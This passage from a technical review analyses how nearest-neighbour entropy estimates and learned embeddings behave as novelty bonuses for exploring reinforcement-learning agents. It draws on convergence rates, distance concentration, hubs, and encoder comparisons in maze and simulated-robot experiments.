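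(n log n)^(−1/(d+1)).

For densities with two derivatives in the same average sense, the exponent is −2/(d+2) when d is above 2. If the density stays above some positive number, earlier results give a faster rate. Liu and Abbeel's agent uses fifteen-dimensional embeddings. Here is how many times more data it takes to halve the error, ignoring logarithms and constants.

| Density | Error shrinks like | d = 4 | d = 10 | d = 15 | d = 50 |
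|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz | n^(−1/(d+1)) | 32 | 2,048 | 65,536 | 2^51, or about 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| two derivatives | n^(−2/(d+2)) | 8 | 64 | 362 | 67 million |
| Lipschitz and never near zero | n^(−4/(d+4)) | 4 | 11 | 27 | 12,000 |

Under the first row, an agent with a million recorded states in ten dimensions would need about two billion states to halve its worst-case error, and in 50 dimensions no agent could collect enough states to do so.

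The third row looks much better. It assumes a density bounded away from zero on a fairly smooth region, which *Efficient Estimation of High Information Projections using Nearest Neighbours* (2026) still describes as the more usual condition for nearest-neighbour methods. But an agent looking for novelty can't rely on this assumption, because the states it is looking for have almost no visits.

Jiao and colleagues prove that the Kozachenko-Leonenko estimator with any fixed k matches the first two rows, up to logarithmic factors, and does not require knowing how smooth the density is. Their theorem assumes independent samples and joins opposite faces of the cube so there are no edges. Under those conditions, the slow rate comes from the problem itself. A different estimator could improve the constants or exploit extra structure in the data, but it could not improve the worst-case rate by much.

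These figures describe the hardest density in each class, and the density of a particular agent's visits may be easier to estimate. Including the logarithm also helps a little. Starting from 10,000 points in ten dimensions, it lowers the first factor from 2,048 to about 1,160. Statisticians still use the estimator, but with some care about where they apply it. *A New Estimator of Kullback–Leibler Divergence via Shannon Entropy* (2026) recommends nearest-neighbour methods particularly for a moderate number of dimensions.

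An agent also needs to know only which policy has more entropy, so a bias that was the same for every policy would do no harm. But the leading bias term in Berrett and colleagues' formula changes with the policy, because it depends on the curvature of the density, with extra weight where visits are rare.

### States with fewer dimensions than coordinates

The relevant d may be far smaller than the number of coordinates. Singh and Póczos bound the bias by a constant times (k/n)^(β/D), where D is the intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which the data vary. The exponent β measures smoothness, up to 2. *Non-Parametric Inference Adaptive to Intrinsic Dimension* (2019) proves that the distance from a point to its k-th neighbour shrinks at a rate set by the intrinsic dimension around that point. *Kernel Integrated R²* (2026) finds a similar benefit from low intrinsic dimension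 for a nearest-neighbour measure of statistical dependence rather than entropy.

The states a robot reaches may have low intrinsic dimension, because a robot has many sensors but few motors, and its policy chooses the motor commands from the sensor readings. *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* (Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris, 2025) proves that the states an agent reaches shortly after a given start concentrate near a surface of at most 2a + 1 dimensions, where a is the number of action dimensions. The proof assumes an environment without randomness and a very wide two-layer neural network trained in very small steps.

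They then estimated the intrinsic dimension of the states that trained agents visited in four simulated robot tasks. All four estimates were below 2a + 1 and far below the number of state variables. In a separate toy system with one action and between 3 and 10 state variables, the estimate never exceeded 3, even though a controller free to vary its actions over time could have reached every state.

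For a simulated cheetah with six motorised joints, the bound is 13 dimensions. If the rates for a cube carry over to the surface, halving the worst-case error takes about 16,000 times more data for a Lipschitz density and about 180 times more for one with two derivatives. These increases are far smaller than in 50 dimensions, but still large.

The measurements also come from agents trained to do a task, whose behaviour is repetitive. An exploring agent tries to spread out, and its visits over a training run come from many policies, so they may well fill more dimensions. A smooth encoder cannot add dimensions to the states it receives, but camera images may add some that are unrelated to the robot, such as the movement of leaves in the background, and the encoder may keep them.

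### Ranking two states

The novelty bonus depends more on which of two states is rarer than on the total entropy. An entropy estimate averages n terms, one per state, so their random errors largely cancel, but a bonus is just one of those terms and keeps its error. Devroye and Györfi note that the density estimate behind the k = 1 formula does not generally converge to the true density at a given point as the sample grows, even though the average of its logarithm converges to the entropy.

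A short calculation, not taken from the cited papers, gives the chance that the rarer of two states gets the larger bonus. It uses the known fact, which Jiao and colleagues also rely on, that the probability in a state's k-NN ball follows a Beta(k, n − k) distribution, whatever the density.

Suppose that the visits are independent, that the density is constant inside each ball and that the two balls are far apart. State A has density f, and state B is half as common, with density f/2. Let G be n times the probability contained in a state's ball. For large n, the values of G for the two states are independent and both follow a gamma distribution with shape k. Probability is density times volume, so

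G_A = n f V ρ_Aᵈ and G_B = n (f/2) V ρ_Bᵈ.

State B therefore has the longer distance exactly when 2G_B is greater than G_A, which is the same as

G_A / (G_A + G_B) < 2/3.

The ratio on the left follows a Beta(k, k) distribution. For k = 1 this is uniform between 0 and 1, so the chance is 2/3, or 67%. For k = 3, the chance of a value below x is 10x³ − 15x⁴ + 6x⁵, which is 79% at x = 2/3. Replacing 2/3 with 10/11 gives the chances for a state that is a tenth as common.

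| k | Rarer state wins if half as common | Rarer state wins if a tenth as common |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 91% |
| 3 | 79% | 99% |
| 5 | 86% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 94% | over 99.9% |

These results do not depend directly on the number of dimensions or the size of the sample. More visits do not improve the ranking unless k grows with them, and more dimensions do not damage it as long as the density is constant inside each ball. Ranking is therefore much easier than estimating entropy when the differences in density are large, but the assumption of constant density becomes less plausible as the balls widen.

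Raising k makes the ranking steadier but widens the balls. In ten dimensions, increasing k from 1 to 3 raises the leading bias term in Berrett and colleagues' formula by 32%.

Random mistakes in the ranking may also matter less to an agent than they appear to in the table, because a learning algorithm receives many bonuses from the same region and partly averages them. Averaging does not remove systematic errors, such as extra distance at a corner or from a stretched embedding.

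### How small a stretch can hide a difference in density

The same assumptions give the size of the signal that the bonus has to detect. This derivation, too, is not taken from the cited papers. Rearranging the formula for G gives

ρ = [G / (n f V)]^(1/d).

In d dimensions, halving the density f around a state multiplies the typical k-nearest-neighbor distance there by 2^(1/d). An encoder that stretches lengths around the state by that factor has the same effect on the novelty bonus.

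| Dimensions | Increase in distance when density halves | Drop in density that matches a doubling of local scale |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41% | 4 times |
| 10 | 7% | 1,024 times |
| 15 | 4.7% | 33,000 times |
| 50 | 1.4% | about 10¹⁵ times |

In ten dimensions, if the encoder stretches the surroundings of the common state by 7%, the two states become equally novel on average. The same stretch around another ordinary state makes that state appear half as common as it is. In 50 dimensions, a 1.4% stretch is enough for either effect. None of the encoders described earlier is guaranteed to keep its local scale constant to within 7%, let alone 1.4%.

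A 7% difference in distance can still be informative in ten dimensions, because the random scatter of distances is also small. For k = 1, the standard deviation of log ρ is 1.28/d, while halving the density changes log ρ by 0.69/d. Both are proportional to 1/d, which is why the ranking did not depend on dimension. Stretching distances by a given percentage changes log ρ by the same amount in every dimension, so as dimensions are added, this change grows relative to both the effect of density and the random scatter.

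A larger k reduces the noise in the novelty estimate, but when the encoder distorts distances, it can also make a wrong ranking more consistent. Suppose one state is twice as common as another, and the encoder stretches distances around the common one by 15% in ten dimensions, or by 2.8% in 50. These are about twice the percentages that would make the two look equally common, so the common state now looks half as common as the rare one. The rare state gets the larger bonus only 33% of the time at k = 1, 21% at k = 3 and 6% at k = 10.

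Raising distances to the power d, as Liu and Abbeel do, turns the factor of 2^(1/d) back into a factor of 2, but it also raises the encoder's stretch to the same power, so the balance between them is unchanged. A low intrinsic dimension does help. If the embeddings lie on a surface of m dimensions, m replaces d, and on a two-dimensional surface an encoder would have to stretch lengths by 41% to hide a halving of density.

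### Assumptions that exploring agents break

Nearly all of these results assume independent samples, which makes the problem easier than the one an agent faces. Without independence, the bonus can measure something other than rarity. Suppose a robot moves through an unexplored region in steps of length 0.05. If the search for neighbours includes the current episode, the previous state is always a neighbour at distance 0.05. With k = 1, the bonus then measures the robot's speed more than the rarity of its surroundings. With k = 3, it measures the distance covered in two or three steps.

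Young and Dunson (2019), in *Consistent Entropy Estimation for Stationary Time Series*, extend the theory to samples that depend on one another. They prove that the bias still goes to zero if the dependence fades quickly enough over time, and they say it has to fade faster in higher dimensions. The rate at which the bias is guaranteed to shrink is no better than about N^(−1/(d+1)), even when the density is smooth and has light tails. In their simulations of a simple random process with a bell-curve density, the bias behaved as the theory predicted.

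Their process is also stationary, meaning that its distribution stays the same over time. A learning agent's policy changes with every update, and its replay buffer mixes states from many policies, so an entropy estimate from the buffer describes at best that mixture. This may be acceptable if the aim is a varied dataset, since the mixture is then what matters, but the estimate is a poor guide to what the current policy does.

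Theory written for exploring agents can make the same simplification. *Enhancing Diversity In Parallel Agents* (De Paola, Zamboni and colleagues, 2025) bounds the gap between the entropy of a policy's visits and the entropy of a sample. The bound covers independent draws from one fixed distribution over a finite set of states, but the paper's agents collect trajectories.

It is also very cautious. For an even spread over 100 states, it requires about 36 billion samples to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the sample entropy is no more than 0.1 too low. In practice, 10,000 independent samples would give a value typically only about 0.005 too low. A large requirement of this sort shows only that the proof depends on having that many samples. The minimax rates are stronger evidence of difficulty because they come with proofs that no estimator can do better in the worst case.

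The theorems also assume that the coordinates are fixed before data collection. Seo and colleagues' random encoder and Mutti and colleagues' hand-picked simulator variables meet this condition, but encoders that train alongside the agent do not. Liu and Abbeel's encoder learns from the states whose distances it later determines, so each embedding depends on all the states used in training, and the embeddings would not be independent even if the states were. An encoder may also place images from its training set closer together or farther apart than equally different images it has never seen, and the agent would treat that as a difference in novelty.

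Training the encoder on one set of states and measuring distances within a second, independent set would restore the condition. But the two sets are hard to keep independent when an agent is exploring, because the bonus computed from earlier states determines where the agent goes next.

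## Numerical tests: nearest-neighbour distances on known distributions and in learned embeddings

Minimax rates describe how fast errors shrink as the sample grows, but not how large they are for a given sample. To measure their size, researchers draw samples from a distribution with known entropy and compare the estimates with the true value. They can't do this with an agent's embeddings, because the true entropy is unknown, so they use a simpler test of whether the distances still distinguish near points from far ones.

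### Samples with a known entropy

For *Estimation of Shannon differential entropy*, Mbanefo Madukaife and Ho Dang Phuc compared 27 estimators, six of which use nearest neighbours. They drew samples of 10, 50 and 100 points in one, two, three and five dimensions, and repeated every case 10,000 times. The samples came from three distributions: a uniform cube, a bell curve, and an exponential distribution, which is densest at a hard edge at zero and thins out from there. Their main measure was the root mean squared error, which combines bias and random scatter. These are their results for the standard Kozachenko-Leonenko estimator with 100 points.

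| Distribution | Dimensions | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| uniform | 1 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| uniform | 5 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| exponential | 1 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| exponential | 5 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 1.05 |
| bell curve | 1 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| bell curve | 5 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

An error of 0.60 is equivalent to estimating that the points fill either about 1.8 times their true volume or a little over half of it.

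The best k falls as dimensions are added only for the two distributions with edges, from 5 in one dimension to 3 in two and 1 in both three and five. A larger k widens the balls, which worsens the bias at edges. The bell curve has no edge, and k = 5 is still the best of the three values in five dimensions.

More data also reduces the error less in five dimensions than in one. For the uniform distribution and k = 1, going from 10 points to 100 cuts the error in one dimension from 0.47 to 0.15, the factor of √10 expected from random scatter alone. In five dimensions, the error falls only from 1.14 to 0.60.

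The main alternative in several dimensions is kernel density estimation, which replaces each point with a small smooth bump and adds up the bumps. With 100 points in five dimensions, its error was 0.35 for the uniform distribution and 0.39 for the exponential, both well below the nearest-neighbour errors. But for the normal distribution its error was 1.29, five times the nearest-neighbour error at k = 1.

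Some of the review's other numbers are unreliable. Many of the biases it reports exceed the root mean squared error, which is impossible. Its version of the estimator by Kraskov and colleagues has errors of about 7 to 8 in five dimensions, apparently because of a mistake in the formula. The printed formula gives values that are too high by 2d log 2, which is 6.9 when d = 5, so these errors are not evidence against the original estimator.

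Madukaife and Ho Dang Phuc also mention several estimators designed to reduce the bias, but did not test them. Charzynska and Gambin proposed a correction for high dimensions in 2015. Lombardi and Pant dropped the assumption that density is constant inside the ball in 2016, and Lord and colleagues replaced the ball with an ellipsoid shaped by the neighbours in 2018.

Exploring agents work with far more than five dimensions and 100 points. Liu and Abbeel's agent uses 15 dimensions, and other encoders may use 50 or more. A rough calculation, not taken from the cited papers, extends the test to 50 dimensions. Suppose that 10,000 independent points follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The squared distance from a given point to a random other one then follows a noncentral chi-squared distribution, and the extreme lower tail of that distribution gives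 the distance to the nearest neighbour.

For k = 1, the estimate is about 4.6 too high, against a true entropy of 71. Random scatter would contribute only about 0.05, so nearly all of the error is bias. The estimator also understates how rare outlying points are. The density at a point whose squared distance from the centre is 60 is 22,000 times lower than at a point whose squared distance is 40 (the average is 50), but the nearest-neighbour estimate is only about 600 times lower. The estimator still ranks the two points correctly on average.

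### Distance concentration

Beyer and colleagues (1999) asked when "nearest neighbour" stops being meaningful. *Foundations of Vector Retrieval* (Bruch, 2024) gives their theorem in a general form. If the variance of the distance to a random point becomes negligible relative to the square of its mean, the farthest point in a sample is almost exactly as far away as the nearest.

When coordinates are independent, a squared distance is a sum of d independent terms, one per coordinate. Its mean grows in proportion to d but its standard deviation grows only as √d, so the relative spread shrinks as 1/√d. Bruch simulated a million points with independent coordinates and 1,000 queries, and the ratio of the largest to the smallest distance fell towards 1 as the number of dimensions grew.

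Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 distances between bell-curve points. In 300 dimensions, no two points were closer than 20, and most distances were around 25. The exact figures are easy to calculate:

| | 3 dimensions | 300 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| average distance between two points | 2.3 | 24.5 |
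| standard deviation of that distance | 0.95 | 1.0 |
| average distance from the centre to a point | 1.6 | 17.3 |

The distances in 300 dimensions vary as much as before in absolute terms, but around a much larger average, so a bonus of log(1 + ρ) differs less between states. In three dimensions, states at distances of 1 and 4 from their neighbours would earn 0.69 and 1.61. In 300 dimensions, the same gap of 3, now between 23 and 26, gives 3.18 and 3.30. Every state earns a large and nearly equal novelty bonus, and the small differences are easily lost among other sources of noise in training.

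Concentration alone doesn't change the order of the bonuses much, because their random variation also shrinks. A designer could subtract the average bonus and scale up the remaining differences, but this would also amplify the effect of any uneven stretching by the encoder.

### Hubs

Each point in a sample has k nearest neighbours, so on average each point also appears in the neighbour lists of k others. In low dimensions, most points appear in about k lists. In high dimensions, a few points, called hubs, appear in a great many lists, while most appear in few or none.

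The points in 300 dimensions show why. Their squared distances from the centre average 300, with a standard deviation of about 25. A point with a squared distance of 250 is not unusual, but its squared distance to a typical other point averages 550, compared with 600 for a point at the average distance from the centre. It has this small advantage in nearly every comparison. An approximate calculation suggests that, in a sample of 10,000, such a point would be the nearest neighbour of roughly ten others, compared with an average of one.

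An agent's memory may contain more extreme cases, such as a state exactly at the centre of the embedding. That state would be about 17 from everything else, whereas the nearest of 10,000 ordinary points is about 21 away, so it would be the nearest neighbour of practically every state the agent reached. With k = 1, the bonus would then measure how far a state is from the centre, and the other 9,999 memories would hardly matter. States near the centre would look familiar even if the agent had never been anywhere like them. A larger k gives some protection, because it takes k such memories to have the same effect.

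Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, tracked concentration and hubs from 2 to 10,000 dimensions. To isolate the effects of geometry, Lopez Fune used randomly generated vectors rather than embeddings from a trained network, drawing 500 at a time from seven distributions, including skewed, sparse and heavy-tailed ones. Once every coordinate had the same mean and variance, the relative spread of distances declined in the same way for all seven. Cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths, also concentrated, with values bunched near zero for all seven distributions from about 100 dimensions on. Hubs became more pronounced as dimensions increased.

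Lopez Fune also shifted the vectors slightly and repeated the search. The nearest neighbour changed more often in higher dimensions. This is a serious problem for a search engine, which returns the neighbour itself. A novelty bonus uses only the distance, so it changes very little when another point almost equally far away becomes the nearest. Hubs are a greater concern for an agent because they can change the distance.

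Nielsen and colleagues looked for hubs in five trained language models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters each, including Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They gave the models 50,000 passages of 20 words from each of three text collections. They called a point a hub if it was among the ten nearest neighbours of at least 100 other points.

Whether the hubs were harmful depended on what the researchers compared. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) by comparing its vector for the passage with a vector for each token in its vocabulary. When likelier tokens counted as nearer, every model and collection had at least one hub that was among the ten nearest tokens for more than 10,000 passages. But the hubs were tokens such as "the" and the comma, which really are likely in many places. On one collection, the top prediction of the model Pythia was right 39% of the time when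 it was a hub and 28% when it was not.

When they compared two passages, or two vocabulary entries, by Euclidean distance, however, Nielsen and colleagues generally found hubs that were close to many points without being related to them. They advise against such comparisons without a correction. A nearest-neighbour novelty bonus relies on the same kind of comparison, between the embeddings of two states. Hubs also appeared in some cases where the distances had not concentrated, so a designer who checks only the spread of distances could miss them.

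Local scaling, one of the corrections that Nielsen and colleagues list, adjusts the distance between two points for how far each is from its own neighbours. In a novelty bonus, this could remove the signal that marks a state as rare, which is its large distance from its neighbours.

### When neighbours remain correct

Nearly equal distances can still be in the right order. In *The Curse Revisited*, Vandaele, Kang and colleagues (2022) treat each observed vector as a true position plus independent random noise in every coordinate. For three points x, y and z, with y truly closer to x than z is, they derive the probability that y is still closer after the noise is added. They define the signal as the squared distance from x to z minus the squared distance from x to y. As the number of dimensions d increases, the observed order is almost certainly right if the signal grows faster than √d, but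 right only about half the time if it grows more slowly.

If x and y have the same true position and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, their formula gives the following values.

| Dimensions | True squared distance from x to z | Typical observed distance to y | Typical observed distance to z | Chance that y is observed as closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 | 24.5 | 26.5 | 93% |
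| 10,000 | 100 | 141.4 | 141.8 | 61% |
| 10,000 | 3,333 | 141.4 | 152.8 | over 99.9% |

In the first and last rows, z appears 8% farther away than y, but the order is much more reliable in the last row. The relative spread of distances is therefore a poor guide to whether neighbours are correct. That depends on whether the added coordinates carry information about the state. Going from 300 coordinates to 10,000 makes neighbours less reliable if the new ones contain only noise, and more reliable if they separate states as well as the old ones did.

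The result assumes that the noise is independent across coordinates. A flickering screen in the agent's view would change many coordinates together, and an encoder may represent it as accurately as the agent's own position. The flicker would then be part of the true position as the theorem defines it, so an agent that found the correct neighbours could still treat each new flicker as a new state.

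Distances in real data also concentrate less than distances between points with independent coordinates. He, Kumar and Chang (2012), in *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search*, define relative contrast as the average distance to a random point divided by the average distance to the nearest one. A value near 1 means the nearest neighbour is hardly closer than a random point. They measured relative contrast on four collections of 95,000 image descriptions and counted how many independent directions held 85% of the variance.

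| Image description | Coordinates | Directions with 85% of the variance | Relative contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIFT (local patches) | 128 | 40 | 4.23 |
| GIST (overall layout) | 384 | 71 | 1.78 |
| colour histograms | 1,382 | 22 | 4.81 |
| counts of visual features | 10,000 | 71 | 1.66 |

He, Kumar and Chang's formula would give a contrast of about 1.03 for data with 10,000 independent bell-curve coordinates. The real collection with 10,000 coordinates had a measured contrast of 1.66, close to the 1.87 they predicted from its 71 main directions. Their prediction for colour histograms was less accurate, at 8.10 against a measured 4.81. They found that contrast rises as a collection grows, but very slowly in many dimensions, so a bigger memory would help an exploring agent only a little.

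These are hand-designed image descriptions from 2012, not neural network outputs, but they show that the problem can be much milder than the number of coordinates suggests. The same may be true for an agent whose embeddings vary in only a few directions, which might be the case for a robot with few motors.

Clustered data are another exception. Bruch points out that when data form separate clusters, finding the nearest cluster remains meaningful even if ranking the points inside it does not. An agent in a building might reliably detect that a room is new, yet get almost arbitrary bonuses for moving around inside it.

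### When something optimises the estimate

The tests so far all measure distances in a fixed sample. An exploring agent uses the distances to decide where to go, so it favours the states with the largest bonuses, which tend to be those whose novelty the estimator exaggerates most. Suppose that 1,000 states are equally common and k = 1. By chance, the ball around the highest-scoring state will contain about 7.5 times as much probability as the average ball, and the state will look that much rarer than average. The error can therefore be large in the states the agent prefers, even if it is modest when averaged over a sample.

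New visits to a region partly correct a chance error of this kind, but they don't correct a stretched embedding. A simulation on a fixed sample can't show how long an agent would pursue such an error, because that depends on the agent's learning algorithm and environment, which the simulation doesn't include.

Mikulasch and Zenke (2026), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching*, come closer, although they trained an image encoder, not an agent. The training pulled the embeddings of related images together while maximising an estimate of the embeddings' entropy. They tried a nearest-neighbour estimator, a kernel estimator and a formula that assumes a bell curve, with embeddings on a sphere or in a flat space. They then tested how well a linear classifier could recognise images from the embeddings. The combination of estimator and space clearly affected accuracy,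 but fairly basic estimators worked well if they were robust and easy to optimise.

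## Agent experiments that change only the encoder

A controlled test of an encoder changes only the function that produces the embeddings and keeps the environment, the learning algorithm and the bonus formula the same. Two experiments from 2020 and 2021 came close to this, and their results for encoders with random weights seem to conflict. A random encoder left the agent stepping back and forth between two cells of a maze in one experiment, but beat every trained encoder in the other.

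### A maze with flickering walls

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues built a grid world called Random Disco Maze to test the episodic bonus of *Never Give Up*. Each episode starts in a newly generated maze of 21 by 21 cells, all of which the agent can see. The agent gets no task reward. It moves one cell at a time, and stepping into a wall ends the episode. At every time step, the program randomly picks one of five colours for each piece of wall. The colours don't affect what the agent can do, but because they keep changing, it almost never sees the same image twice.

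The researchers measured the share of maze positions the agent visited. With an encoder trained by inverse dynamics (predicting the action that led from one image to the next), the agent learned to search systematically. It followed each branch as far as it could, then backtracked, often for a few dozen steps, to reach an unexplored one. With a fixed random projection, the agent learned to avoid the walls but did not explore, because stepping between two cells produced new embeddings at every step. An agent with an RND bonus failed in the same way.

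The bonus formula helps explain the failure. Let ρⱼ be the distance to the j-th of the ten nearest embeddings from the current episode, and let m² be the running average of squared neighbour distances. Each neighbour gets a similarity score,

Kⱼ = ε / (ρⱼ²/m² + ε),

with ε = 0.01 in the maze. The score is 1 for an exact repeat and about 0.01 at a typical distance, so the sum of the ten scores works as a rough count of earlier visits. The bonus is

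1 / (√ΣKⱼ + 0.001).

| Ten nearest memories | Sum of scores | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| all at a typical distance | 0.10 | 3.2 |
| one exact repeat, nine at a typical distance | 1.09 | 0.96 |
| ten exact repeats | 10 | 0.32 |

If the encoder recognises repeated positions, an agent that moves back and forth between two cells soon earns only a tenth of what it would earn by finding new cells.

A rough count, not taken from the paper, shows why a random projection does not recognise them. A maze of this size has about 220 wall cells. About 176 of them, give or take 6, differ in colour between any two images, while a change in the agent's position alters only 2 cells. If the projection gives every cell similar weight, an earlier image from the same position is closer than one from another position only about 59% of the time. Dividing by m² then removes what little information the distances might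 carry, because they are all about equal and every ratio comes out close to 1. The agent therefore collects a novelty reward of about 3.2 per step for as long as it stays alive.

Training pushes the encoder to represent position, which helps to predict actions, but does not push it to represent wall colours. The encoder can still keep information that its training does not require. In Montezuma's Revenge, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues trained a linear readout to recover facts about the game from the embeddings. The readout located the player to within about 12 units, less than a tenth of the range. It got the room wrong a little over 20% of the time, compared with 96% for random guessing, even though predicting an action does not require knowing the room.

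Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues gave the agent hand-picked variables (position, room, level and number of keys) and let its memory last for three episodes. The agent tried a different combination of keys and doors in each episode, and its average score rose from 14,660 in the first to 34,040 in the third. With learned embeddings, it did not vary the combinations, apparently because the embedding represented the number of keys too weakly to affect what the agent treated as new. The inverse-dynamics encoder is trained on single steps, and holding a key rarely changes what the next step looks like. The researchers acknowledge that their encoder may miss consequences that take more than two steps to appear.

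### Random weights on simulated robots

Seo and colleagues asked whether an encoder needs training at all. They used the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated robots and simple machines, and gave the agent camera images as states. Their base agent, RAD, learns tasks from randomly cropped images. To its task reward they added a bonus equal to the distance to the third-nearest neighbour, divided by a running estimate of its standard deviation. (They left out the logarithm here and report similar results with it.)

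They compared four encoders. One was a small convolutional network with fixed random weights and 50 outputs. Two others trained continually alongside the agent, one by inverse dynamics and one by contrastive learning, which matches altered copies of the same image. The last was ResNet-50, a large network trained on ImageNet photographs and then kept fixed. The encoders that trained were separate from the policy's own image encoder, so their quality could affect the agent only through the bonus. This is a good design, because with a shared encoder it would be hard to separate the effect of a better bonus from the effect of better input to the policy.

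Over five runs per task, the agent with the random encoder learned faster than the agents with the other three encoders. Learning was measured by task return, the total reward from the task, and not by the range of states the agent visited. The random encoder also took little computation. In Hopper Hop, where a one-legged robot has to hop forward, the inverse-dynamics version needed about twice as much for the same 500,000 steps.

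In a smaller but more direct test of exploration, Seo and colleagues trained the hopper for 500,000 steps with no task reward. They then estimated the entropy of the states it visited, using the simulator's variables for the robot's body so that no encoder could distort the measurement. Over three runs, the estimate was higher with the random encoder than with contrastive learning or inverse dynamics.

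### Why the two results differ

The two experiments differ in more than the encoder that won.

| | Random Disco Maze | Control Suite comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant variation | all wall colours change at every step | very little |
| Best encoder | inverse dynamics | fixed random weights |
| Changes to a trained encoder | once per episode | throughout training |
| Task reward | none | yes, plus the bonus |
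| Score | share of positions visited | task return |

Irrelevant variation in the images probably matters most. An untrained convolutional network roughly preserves how similar two images look. In the Control Suite, almost every change in the image comes from the robot's movement, so similar images usually mean similar states. In the maze, nearly all the difference between two images comes from the walls.

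Drift, the change in distances as an encoder trains, is the other part of the usual explanation. Seo and colleagues credit the stability of distances under a fixed encoder. *Never Give Up* instead limits drift by updating the encoder for the bonus once per episode and emptying the memory at the start of each episode, so the agent does not compare embeddings from very different stages of training.

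The maze experiment shows that inverse dynamics can handle variation that makes a random encoder fail, because both encoders were tested with the same walls. Neither paper reports the matching control, a random encoder in a maze with fixed colours. Seo and colleagues examined robot images whose background colour changed at random. The nearest neighbours in raw pixels had the same background, while those found by an ensemble of random encoders had similar joint positions. This comparison shows which images the encoders represent as similar, but not how an agent would behave. A single changing background is also much easier to ignore than two hundred pieces of wall that change independently.

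The evidence on drift is mixed. The random encoder beat both of the encoders that kept training, which fits the explanation. But it also beat ResNet-50, whose weights were fixed too, so stability alone isn't enough for an encoder to do well. Seo and colleagues suggest that the ImageNet photographs used to train ResNet-50 look too different from simulated robots for it to be useful. They also set up a frozen encoder trained by contrastive learning on images from related robot tasks. This is a more direct control for drift, but they discuss only the comparison with ResNet-50.

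The comparison may also have changed which states the agent searched for neighbours. With a fixed encoder, the agent can store each embedding once and search all 100,000. If the encoder keeps training, the stored embeddings go out of date. The compute that Seo and colleagues report for those versions is far too low for re-encoding the whole buffer at every update, so those agents must have searched a smaller sample or used outdated embeddings. Part of the random encoder's advantage could therefore come from a better search.

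The evidence from Atari games is mixed. Seo and colleagues tested six games with three runs each, and the random encoder again beat the contrastively trained one. However, they tried three weights for the bonus with the random encoder and only two with the contrastive one, and they chose the extra weight for two of the six games.

Liu and Abbeel found the opposite with their agent, APT, which explores without a task reward before it learns each game. Over 26 games, replacing the contrastive encoder with a fixed random one lowered the median score from 47.5 to 33.2 and the mean from 69.6 to 41.1, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is an expert human. If the policy also read its images through the fixed encoder, some of this drop would come from worse playing rather than worse exploration.

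Atari screens show more things the player does not control than Control Suite images do, so if training the encoder helped on Atari, that would fit the explanation based on irrelevant variation. A decisive experiment would test random and trained encoders on both flickering and steady images, and freeze some of the trained encoders partway through.

### What the APT and Proto-RL encoders learn

Contrastive learning and inverse dynamics both train an encoder without labels, but they shape distances differently. APT trains on shifted and recoloured copies of a batch of images, two of each. For each copy, the loss is

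−log [exp(similarity to the other copy) / Σ exp(similarity to copies of other images)].

The denominator pushes each copy away from copies of every other image in the batch, most strongly from the ones currently most similar to it. If the batch includes a frame from a fraction of a second later, the loss pushes that frame away too, even if hardly anything has moved. So the choice of shifts and colours specifies which changes to ignore, but the loss doesn't specify which different states should be close together.

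Contrastive learning needs alterations that don't change what an observation contains. Seo and colleagues tried it in small grid worlds where the agent receives a compact code of the objects in front of it, and it did not work well. Shifting a photograph slightly preserves its content, but shifting a 7-by-7 grid of objects moves a door or a key.

Random Disco Maze might well defeat APT's encoder, although neither paper tests this. The wall colours identify each image almost uniquely, so the encoder could easily use them to match two copies of the same image. Changing the colours of a whole copy at once would not fully hide the pattern. An encoder that uses this shortcut would represent the wall colours, which the agent should ignore.

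Liu and Abbeel also raise the concern that contrastive learning tends to spread embeddings evenly over a sphere. If it did this perfectly for any set of images, the embeddings would have high entropy however the agent behaved, and the agent would gain nothing by exploring. To check, they trained a second agent in Ms. Pac-Man with a reward for staying alive. The agent with the entropy bonus reached nearly 27 times as many distinct states of the game's memory. The bonus still guided exploration, but the test doesn't measure how much the even spreading weakened it. The contrastive loss also acts on the output of a further network layer, while the bonus uses distances between embeddings taken before that layer, so these embeddings may be less evenly spread than that output.

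*Reinforcement Learning with Prototypical Representations* (Yarats, Fergus and colleagues, 2021) introduces the other encoder in this family. Its method, Proto-RL, learns 512 vectors called prototypes, which serve as cluster centres. The encoder turns the image at one time step into an embedding and predicts which prototypes the next image belongs to. A slowly updated copy of the encoder processes that next image to produce the target for the prediction. Training therefore pulls consecutive states towards the same prototypes. METRA, a later method, bases its whole metric on the number of steps between states.

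If nothing prevented it, the encoder could assign every image to a single prototype and always predict correctly. Yarats and colleagues rule this out by requiring each prototype to receive an equal share of every batch, which pushes the images in a batch apart. This objective should do better than APT's in the flickering maze, because the wall colours change entirely from one image to the next, so the agent's approximate position helps to predict the next image but the old colours do not.

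The equal shares may have a side effect. If 90% of a batch comes from one room, about 90% of the prototypes have to divide up that room, and the rest cover everywhere else. The encoder would then stretch the familiar room and compress the unfamiliar places, which works against a bonus that depends on distance. The effect should weaken as the agent's visits become more even. Yarats and colleagues show that in a simple U-shaped maze, both the visits and the prototypes spread over the whole space during training, so the problem did not stop exploration there.

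Proto-RL also changes where the agent looks for neighbours. When the agent has just found a new area, APT's random minibatch may contain none of the few states recorded there, which makes the distance far too large. Proto-RL uses the prototypes to pick four candidates per cluster, or 2,048 in total, so that the candidates include states from rare regions. Entropy estimates varied less with these candidates than with random ones. Seo and colleagues had a related problem when they combined their bonus with Dreamer, an agent that trains on short stretches of consecutive states. They raised k from 3 to 50 so that a state's neighbours would not all come from its own stretch.

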